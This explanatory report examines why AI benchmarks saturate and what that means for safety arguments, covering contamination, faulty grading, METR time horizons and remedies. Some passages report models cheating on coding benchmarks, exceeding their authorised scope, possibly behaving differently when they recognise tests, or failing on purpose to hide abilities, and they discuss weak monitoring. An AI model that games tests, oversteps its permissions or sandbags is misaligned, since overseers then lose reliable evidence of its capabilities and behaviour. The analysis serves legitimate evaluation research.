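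This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained as a result. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but did not estimate what the scores would be without the exposure. Controlled training can measure the effect more directly. Zhou and colleagues (2023), cited by Akhtar and colleagues, found that adding a benchmark's examples to a model's training data significantly raised its score on that benchmark.

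Another way to check for contamination is to compare scores on old and new questions. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but only 39.0% on a new set built from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5% on the same two sets. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would a harder set of flaws, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which explains the drop.

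### Tuning for the test

Even if no test questions leak, a developer can raise its published score by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose it trains ten versions, all with a true success rate of 95%, and tests each on the same 400 questions. Each score has a standard error of 1.09 points due to chance. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best score will be about 1.7 points above the true rate on average. In practice, the versions will miss many of the same questions, which makes the effect smaller, but shorter tests make it larger. Extra training on the style of question used in a popular benchmark can raise the score further.

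Developers rarely publish the results of versions they discarded, so direct evidence of selection is scarce. However, OpenAI notes that the scores in its GPT-6 Astra table are the maximum at any level of reasoning effort, which makes the model look slightly better than a single fixed setting would. The harness can matter far more. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI says it didn't design those changes for ARC-AGI-3, so the gap is evidence of how much the choice of harness can affect a score, not of tuning.

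Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated optimisation against a fixed test is a major cause of saturation, but some of their results are evidence against this. If developers' attention caused saturation, the benchmarks that appear most often in their reports should be the most saturated. The correlation between frequency and saturation was only 0.05, far from significant. The study may have missed a stronger correlation because it mostly left out benchmarks that appeared in fewer than five reports.

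### Faulty and exploitable grading

Bad grading can cause saturation in two ways. When a grader rejects right answers, it lowers the highest score a system can reach, so good systems get stuck at the same score. When it accepts wrong answers, or a model finds a way to pass without doing the task, weak systems' scores rise to match those of strong ones.

SWE-bench Verified suffered from the first problem as well as from leaks. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned it. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

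| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which isn't in the task description. A correct fix that uses any other name fails. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

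About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. A perfect programmer with no memory of the original fixes would therefore score about 84%. The best system scored 80.9%, only about three points lower. The benchmark was therefore probably closer to saturation than stagnation when ten leading agents were tied between 76% and 80%. The audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the rest may contain more faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

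OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew that advice later in 2026. In its most recent statement, OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified "no longer provided meaningful signal" about programming ability, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with a human supervisor then judged 200 of them broken, while a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

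If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that doesn't cheat should score no more than about 70%, plus whatever it gains from lenient tests that let incomplete fixes through. The best score was 80.3%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests account for some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

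### Too narrow a range of difficulty

Even a well-graded, secret test saturates quickly if its questions are all about equally hard. In the two-parameter model from item response theory, if every question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a rise in ability from −1 to 3 lifts the score from 27% to 95%, which leaves little room for higher scores. If the difficulties are spread evenly from −4 to 4 instead, the same rise lifts the score from 38% to 84%. But the wider test has fewer questions near any one level, so it needs more questions in total to separate two systems of similar ability.

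FrontierMath shows how widely tests can differ in difficulty. In the same month, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems. Epoch AI tried four other models on the Erdős problems, and all of them scored 0%, though they had scored between about 75% and 88% on Tier 4. Problems of intermediate difficulty might have separated the models, because Tier 4 was too easy to rank the best of them and the Erdős set was too hard to rank the rest.

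These tests differ in more than mathematical difficulty. The Erdős problems also require a formal proof within a fixed budget, and formalising a proof can be a huge job. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model might find a proof but run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

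### A survey of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 text-only benchmarks to find which features make a benchmark last, something individual histories can't reveal. They started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those with clear scoring, recent public results and appearances in at least five reports, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties, along with its top five scores, from which they calculated the saturation index.

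By that index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. The study tested six hypotheses about the reasons:

| Hypothesis | What the comparison found |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference (56 public, 4 private) |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | More saturation in English, but the multilingual tests were 16 months younger on average |
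| Tests written by people resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Less saturation in expert-written tests of similar age; synthetic tests were too new to judge |
| Closed-ended tests, such as multiple choice, saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference (28 closed, 31 open) |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | A modest trend with age, not statistically significant; no significant link with use once age was taken into account |
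| Tests built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference (14 templated, 46 not) |

The index also counts stagnant benchmarks, so the figure of 29 can include tests whose top scores are well below the maximum. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to avoid contamination, has one of the highest index values, 0.99, although its best scores are around 79%. Many labels would also change if questions were counted differently. It is safer to say that about half of these benchmarks did not clearly separate the leading models than that half had reached their ceilings.

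The study's result on private tests is weak because it included only four of them. If none of the four had been saturated, so that all 29 saturated benchmarks were public, chance alone would still produce a split that favourable to private tests about 6% of the time, and a simple count would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. The researchers compared the index values themselves, which is more sensitive, but four tests are too few to support their claim that secrecy does little to delay saturation.

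FrontierMath Tier 4 better supports that advice, because it saturated even though only two of its 43 problems are public. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. But Anthropic's models reached 88% without that access, so a leak to OpenAI can't be the main reason for the rise. Keeping problems private can keep answers out of training data, but a benchmark can still saturate as models get better at mathematics.

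The comparison of closed and open-ended tests is larger but still imprecise. With 28 tests in one group and 31 in the other, saturation rates would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. Open-ended questions could therefore extend a benchmark's life by a useful amount without this study detecting the effect.

Akhtar and colleagues stress age more than any other factor. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is small and could be due to chance. The researchers put more weight on a regression that considers all the properties together, in which age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The regression explains 88% of the variation, but it has many terms and was fitted to only 60 benchmarks, so it could be picking up chance patterns in the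 sample.

The true effect of age may also be larger than it appears in the survey. A benchmark that saturated in 2019 and fell out of use would rarely appear in five developers' reports after 2022, so the old benchmarks in the sample are mostly ones that stayed in use. Because the survey is a snapshot, it can't measure how long any benchmark took to saturate. Researchers would need top scores at regular intervals from each benchmark's release to measure that.

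Benchmarks with more questions appear less saturated partly because the index takes the number of questions into account. With top scores of 95% and 92%, a benchmark of 400 questions has an index of 0.86, or high saturation, while one of 10,000 questions has an index of 0.48, or moderate saturation. The survey therefore adds little to the ordinary statistical case for longer tests.

Expert writing is the one safeguard that the survey favours. The researchers named ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard as expert-written tests that had stayed unsaturated for years. ARC-AGI no longer belongs on that list. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on its first version and 90.4% on its second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra has since reached 98.5% and 95.0%. The survey also classes MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond as expert-written, yet MATH-500 was already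 among its most saturated benchmarks, and GPQA Diamond's top scores at the time, between 82.9% and 87.7%, give an index of about 0.8, which also counts as high. Expert writing may well have kept GPQA useful for its two years, since questions that defeat specialists in neighbouring fields start out hard for models too, but it has not kept the leading models' scores apart for much longer than that.

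## What is lost when a safety test saturates?

When an ordinary benchmark saturates, people lose a way to rank the leading systems. With some safety tests, they also lose part of the case for releasing a model. In a rule-out test, a low score counts as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as doing weeks of AI research without help. Once models pass the test, it no longer provides that evidence.

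### The argument from failure

Someone who can't lift a 20-kilo weight can't carry off a 60-kilo safe. Someone who can lift it may or may not be able to carry the safe. The weight therefore sets an upper limit on a person's strength only if the person fails to lift it. A rule-out test works in the same way, and the safety argument built on it has four premises:

1. A model could cause a certain catastrophe only if it had a certain ability.
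2. A model with that ability would pass the test.
3. The testers got the best performance the model was capable of.
4. The model failed the test.

If all four premises are true, the model lacks the ability and can't cause the catastrophe in that way. Saturation removes premise 4, and the other three don't lead to the conclusion without it, even if they are still true. Passing the test doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because harmless models may pass too.

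Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has the ability. Models with the ability pass the test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 30% of the time. A failure lowers her estimate to under 2%, and a pass raises it to 44%. Once most models without the ability pass too, a pass hardly changes her estimate, as with the leaked invoice test.

Other flaws in a test undermine other premises, and some are worse than saturation because they create false reassurance. Broken tasks undermine premise 2. A perfect programmer would have scored only about 84% on SWE-bench Verified, so models might never have reached an alarm threshold of 90%. A poor harness or a faulty grader undermines premise 3, as with Claude Opus 4.5's first score on CORE-Bench. Leaked questions usually cause errors in the safer direction. They help harmless models pass, so the developer loses its evidence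 of safety, but they don't make a dangerous model look weak.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to measure how much AI agents can do without help comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its unit is the time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The curve can be written as

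P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version of the suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

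The upper limit on a horizon comes from the tasks an agent fails. Suppose an agent completes all five 16-hour tasks in a suite, and β is 1. The chance of five successes would be only 3% if its horizon were 16 hours, 62% if it were 160 hours, and about 95% if it were 1,600 hours. The result makes short horizons implausible but is compatible with any long one, so the estimate no longer has an upper limit.

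METR ran into this problem too. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the top of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times the new estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. But METR acknowledged at the time that even the enlarged suite had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

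The improvement lasted about three weeks. In February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks. Its horizon was about 12 hours, but the interval around that estimate extended to 60. The best models still reliably failed perhaps a dozen tasks in the suite. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From then on, nobody could use the suite to show that a leading model couldn't do a week's work on its own.

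### The November update

METR extended the suite again in November 2026 to include more open-ended tasks and much longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the new version in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

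That rate doesn't clearly show that progress is speeding up. The January version of the suite gave a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, so 3.6 months falls between METR's earlier estimates. But at that rate, a longer suite won't stay useful for long. If its tasks are ten times as long as the old ones, models following this trend will catch up in about a year.

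Long tasks also make the measurements less certain. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of expert work. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

Errors in the human times matter more for a safety threshold than for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in these times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 40 hours could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. That range is too wide for a developer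 who has to show that a model is below a fixed limit.

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans don't make it equally harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecast of when a model will reach a dangerous time horizon depends on which part of the scale the model has to cross.

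Results on the open-ended tasks differed from those on the long ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR's staff could use in their research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

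These failures can restore premise 4 for some dangers. If running an AI research programme requires judgment about what is worth studying, a model that can't design a useful evaluation probably can't run such a programme. But METR has only a few such tasks, and models are improving at them. According to Faisal, every model was "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design a year earlier, while Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". That is hard to reconcile with a finding that no design was good enough to use, unless a design could clear the bar without being useful. Either way, the new limit may not last much longer than the old one.

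### What developers do when models pass

Anthropic had already faced the same loss in its own safety decisions. Its policy calls for stronger protections once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and Anthropic had used low scores on a set of automated tests to rule out that level for earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so its scores could not rule it out. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace a junior colleague who works remotely. They said no, and Anthropic relied on their answer instead.

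By August 2026 Anthropic had a much longer argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk that its models might pursue harmful aims of their own in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. The first of the eight main claims supporting that rating is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed. Most of the others concern how likely the models are to misbehave and whether Anthropic's safeguards would limit the damage. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

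METR's reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they relied on a different part of the case (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

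This makes the loss of rule-out tests more serious. If the main reason to think the models are safe is that they aren't capable enough to do great harm, someone has to keep showing that this is still true. The verdict also goes out of date quickly. It covered models up to July 15 but appeared on October 20. If the horizons of the best models doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown by more than 80% in between.

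A separate review covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Even with extensive internal data, METR still could not determine, months later, whether they had. A good rule-out test would have settled the question in days if the models had clearly failed it.

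### When bad behaviour falls to zero

Other safety tests measure how often a model does something it shouldn't, and these saturate at the bottom of the scale. OpenAI, for example, reported that the rate at which its models exceeded their authorised scope fell from 48% in one model to 0% in another.

A fall of that size is almost certainly real, even if the test was short. A model that still overstepped 48% of the time would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 50 independent trials in a row. The new model's true rate of overstepping is much harder to estimate. If that rate is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

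| Independent trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

A system that fails none of 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%. That might be acceptable for a chatbot that occasionally gives a rude answer. For an agent that handles a million tasks a day and can delete files or move money, it could mean 10,000 incidents daily.

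The trials also have to be independent, but safety tests often repeat a few scenarios with small changes. If a developer runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and a model that behaves well once in a scenario always does so, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as 30, and the limit is about 10%.

A test of bad behaviour can't rank two models that both score 0%, just as a mathematics test can't rank two that both score near its ceiling. One model might misbehave once in 200 tasks and the other once in a million. But people are less likely to notice this kind of saturation, because when every model scores zero, the result looks like success and there is little pressure to replace the test. When every model passes a rule-out test, by contrast, the developer has to find another argument.

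The result is weaker still if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises a share q of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − q)). With 300 clean trials and a model that recognises 90% of them, the limit is 10% instead of 1%. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit, and running more of the same kind doesn't help.

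Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its case, noting that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes. The same awareness threatens premise 3, which rule-out tests rely on, because a model could fail on purpose to appear less capable. A saturated rule-out test at least doesn't have that problem, since a model that passes hasn't hidden its ability.

### Can other evidence carry the argument?

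Developers can correctly reply that a safety argument doesn't depend on one kind of test. It needs a good reason to think that a model can't or won't cause a catastrophe, and other evidence could in principle provide one. But each alternative is slower, less precise or harder for outsiders to check than a test that models clearly fail.

Expert judgment is the closest substitute, because experts can still fail a model that gets top marks on automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial in which staff at Epoch AI gave six models tasks from their own jobs. None met the standard the staff expect of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities. This is good evidence that the models can't yet replace such researchers, but weaker evidence about danger, since a model could fall short of that standard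 and still do a great deal of harm. When a developer surveys its own researchers, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, outsiders have to trust people who have an interest in the answer.

Researchers can also measure how much a model helps the people who use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measure has no obvious ceiling, because a program can nearly always run a little faster. But the pilot covered only one task, and it compared the two models without measuring how much either adds to unaided work. By the time the results came out, Anthropic had released two newer versions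 of Fable.

Monitoring supports a different argument, that a model may be capable of harm but the developer expects to catch it in time. Monitoring also makes the rule of three more useful, because real use supplies far more trials than any test. Three million monitored tasks without an incident would put the likely rate below one in a million, provided that the monitor detects every incident. If it detects only half, the limit doubles. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring may also detect the first incident too late to prevent a catastrophe.

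Outside reviewers can weigh all of this together if a company lets them see it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers broad access to internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them. The reviewers themselves found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

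Field data on how models do the work people give them suggests that benchmarks overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the companies' figures imply horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If dangerous projects are as messy as office work, the leading models are further from being able to carry them out than METR's chart implies.

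These figures still can't set the upper limit that a rule-out test used to provide. Employees hand over tasks as they come up, often with hurried instructions, and Naam's critics have objected that some of the tasks may be impossible. A low success rate under those conditions shows what models usually achieve, but Premise 3 requires evidence of the best they can do. Someone who wanted to misuse a model would choose the task carefully, write better instructions and try many times.

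## Can a benchmark be made to last?

When a benchmark saturates, its makers can score the same tasks more finely, change the tasks, or combine the results with those of other tests. All of these take time or money, and some keep a benchmark useful for much longer than others.

### Grading quality as well as success

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of tasks that AI agents do by typing commands into a computer. One task is to speed up a slow database query. The grading program times the new query but records only whether the time is under a threshold, so an agent that barely passes gets the same credit as one whose query is ten times faster.

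Dong and colleagues re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks to find out how much information pass/fail grading loses. Their clearest example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which answers can always be better or worse. On the official score, which measures quality, the top ten models fall into three significantly different groups. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it beat the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40, and the top ten merged into a single group. Nearly half of all runs beat that contestant, and pass/fail grading doesn't record by how much.

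To keep that information, they propose the score

s = log(J/J₀)/log(J₁/J₀),

where J is the agent's result, J₀ is a weak baseline and J₁ is a strong human or expert result. Results below the baseline score 0, as do answers that fail a validity check, and no task can score more than 3. Suppose an expert makes a program four times as fast as the baseline. An agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. Each doubling of speed earns the same credit, which stops a few tasks with enormous gains from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench this score separated the top ten into three groups again. Partial credit that stopped at the human result left them tied.

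Raising the pass mark is a simpler remedy, but it worked less well. When a pass required beating the contest winner, the top ten of the newer models split into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task. A pass mark chosen to separate those older models left the best newer models tied. A higher pass mark can also make a benchmark look much harder without making it much better at ranking systems. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, raising the mark from 75% to 95% cut the share of passing runs from 54% to 7%, but the order of the systems hardly changed until the mark went above 90%.

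Dong and colleagues conclude that much of the saturation they studied comes from the measurement rather than the tasks, but their results on finer scoring support a narrower claim. ALE-Bench was never a pass/fail benchmark, so its results show how much information such grading would have lost. Two of the benchmarks with finer data officially use pass/fail grading, and the new score helped neither. In METR's suite, fewer than 4% of runs beat the human reference, which left little extra information to recover. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, pass/fail grading separated the top ten into four groups, while the new score separated them into only three.

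Many tasks, such as fixing a bug, also have nothing finer to measure than whether the solution is correct. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified.

When a task has a measurable result, such as a program's speed, recording it is cheap. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models for about $115, changing one or two lines of grading code per task. Three of the models tied under pass/fail grading. On a task about investment portfolios, every run by those three passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. Over all 13 tasks, though, scores based on the recorded measurements separated only one of the three tied pairs, and only narrowly. Two runs by the fourth model had passed by cheating,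 and both stood out in the measurements.

### Asking for the right answer every time

A stricter way to score easy tasks is to require success every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Models were scored on single attempts and on whole families, where they had to succeed consistently across variants and repeated attempts.

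The top five models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on families. Their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a gap of about 12 points, compared with about 2 points on single attempts. The family scores are less precise because there are only 136 families, but by the simple formula the 12-point gap is still nearly three standard errors, compared with about two for the 2-point gap.

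The leading models' mistakes must be concentrated in certain families, so random slips don't account for most of the drop. If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get through four attempts at each of four prompts without a mistake only 61% of the time, and the leading models do much better than that. Visual perception was involved in 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than it did with text, so the exam partly measures that skill.

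The best family score was already 92.4% at release, so the exam may soon stop being useful in its present form. Requiring more repetitions would expose rarer errors. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 independent attempts. But finding an error that happens once in a million attempts takes millions of attempts, so the exam would cost more to run as models became more reliable.

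### More questions and fresh questions

Adding questions of the same kind can separate closer systems, but the number needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the statistical test that Dong and colleagues used can usually detect a gap of about 6.3 points. The largest gap between neighbours in the top ten is 1.4 points. Detecting that would take about 20 times as many tasks, or roughly 10,000, each with a real bug and working tests. A longer benchmark would also measure the bias caused by the tests' mistakes more precisely, but it would not remove it. The share of passing fixes that stricter tests rejected varied by about 2 points between agents, which is more than most of the gaps.

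Item response theory gives a rough estimate of how much longer extra questions keep a benchmark useful. Once the leading system misses fewer than six questions, no later system can beat it by a statistically significant margin. If all questions are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1, the error rate near the top falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of ability. Ten times as many questions therefore extend the useful range by ln 10, or about 2.3 units, which is roughly the difference in ability between a system that scores 50% and one that scores 91%. Adding another 2.3 units requires another tenfold increase in questions.

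Benchmark makers can also replace the questions regularly. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, was an early attempt to do this. Volunteers and paid workers wrote questions to make a current model fail, and other people checked that the model's answers were wrong. Researchers used the questions that fooled the model to train and test the next one, which people then tried to fool. This method finds weaknesses that a fixed test misses. But questions chosen because they fool one model are unfairly hard for that model, and they may look nothing like what ordinary users ask.

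Humanity's First Exam used a milder version. Kelly and colleagues started a family only from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. Over those 20 attempts, a prompt that all five models answered correctly 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of getting in. Such a filter removes prompts that models never miss but lets in many that they nearly always answer correctly.

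Fresh questions prevent leaks more reliably than they prevent saturation. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, sets new problems for each batch. In October 2026 it gave five systems ten problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages, and 30 experts met for two days to grade the answers. ProofCouncil, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Both totals were two higher than in the previous batch, and every problem was solved by at least one system. The graders still found faults to score in the citations, since only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

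Replacing questions also makes it harder to follow progress over time. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports published by seven developers with their flagship models. In a typical report, only a third of the agent results could be compared with those for the same developer's previous flagship, because the benchmark, version or harness had changed. Running a few old systems on the new tasks can make old and new scores comparable again. In a trial on two halves of ALE-Bench, re-running three reference agents came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy of re-running every old model.

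### Epoch AI's four relaxations

A typical reasoning benchmark consists of text questions that are easy to grade, take an expert a few hours at most, and are harder for AI than for the expert. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this design obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of its four features.

The easiest option is to move away from text. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. One person can build a test like this in a week. But it may not last much longer than a text benchmark. The article named ARC-AGI as another example of the type, and GPT-6 Astra has since come close to full marks on its first two versions.

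Longer tasks have had mixed results. METR found them costly to time, and models caught up quickly. Games avoid some of the cost because a computer can keep score. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went in six months from struggling to win the card game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The game is still a useful test because it has harder settings. At the hardest, the leading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wins 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

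Mid-2026 models did worse at another card game, Earthborne Rangers. An expert reached 20 of 21 objectives, but Epoch AI found that models stayed far below that even with a detailed strategy guide, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

MirrorCode applies adjustable difficulty to programming. An agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation. It can run the original but not see its code. The tasks begin with tiny utilities. Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski says the hardest are programs of about 100,000 lines, and the same design could in principle extend to tens of millions. When models master the smaller programs, the makers can keep the setup and choose bigger ones.

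Benchmarks built on work that is hard to grade have left more room for improvement. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The success rate has grown about sixfold, but Claude Fable 5 still failed on about 84% of projects.

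Human judges are slow and expensive. Epoch AI suggests using existing ones, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI models' solutions. AI graders are cheaper, and *Benchmark Factory* (2026) found that they may be good enough for ranking. Replacing a GPT grader with a Claude one raised scores by about 11.5 points but left the order of the agents unchanged. But a shift that large could easily move a system from below a fixed standard to above it, so AI graders are less reliable for judging whether a system is good enough to replace an employee.

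### Problems nobody has solved

The remaining option is to set tasks that even experts can't do. These can be optimisation tasks, since even the best program people have written can usually be made faster, or unsolved mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are far too many grids of that size to search them all, but a program can check a proposed grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. Requiring solutions to be easy to check excludes much of mathematics, because showing that no such object exists usually takes a proof rather than an example a program can check.

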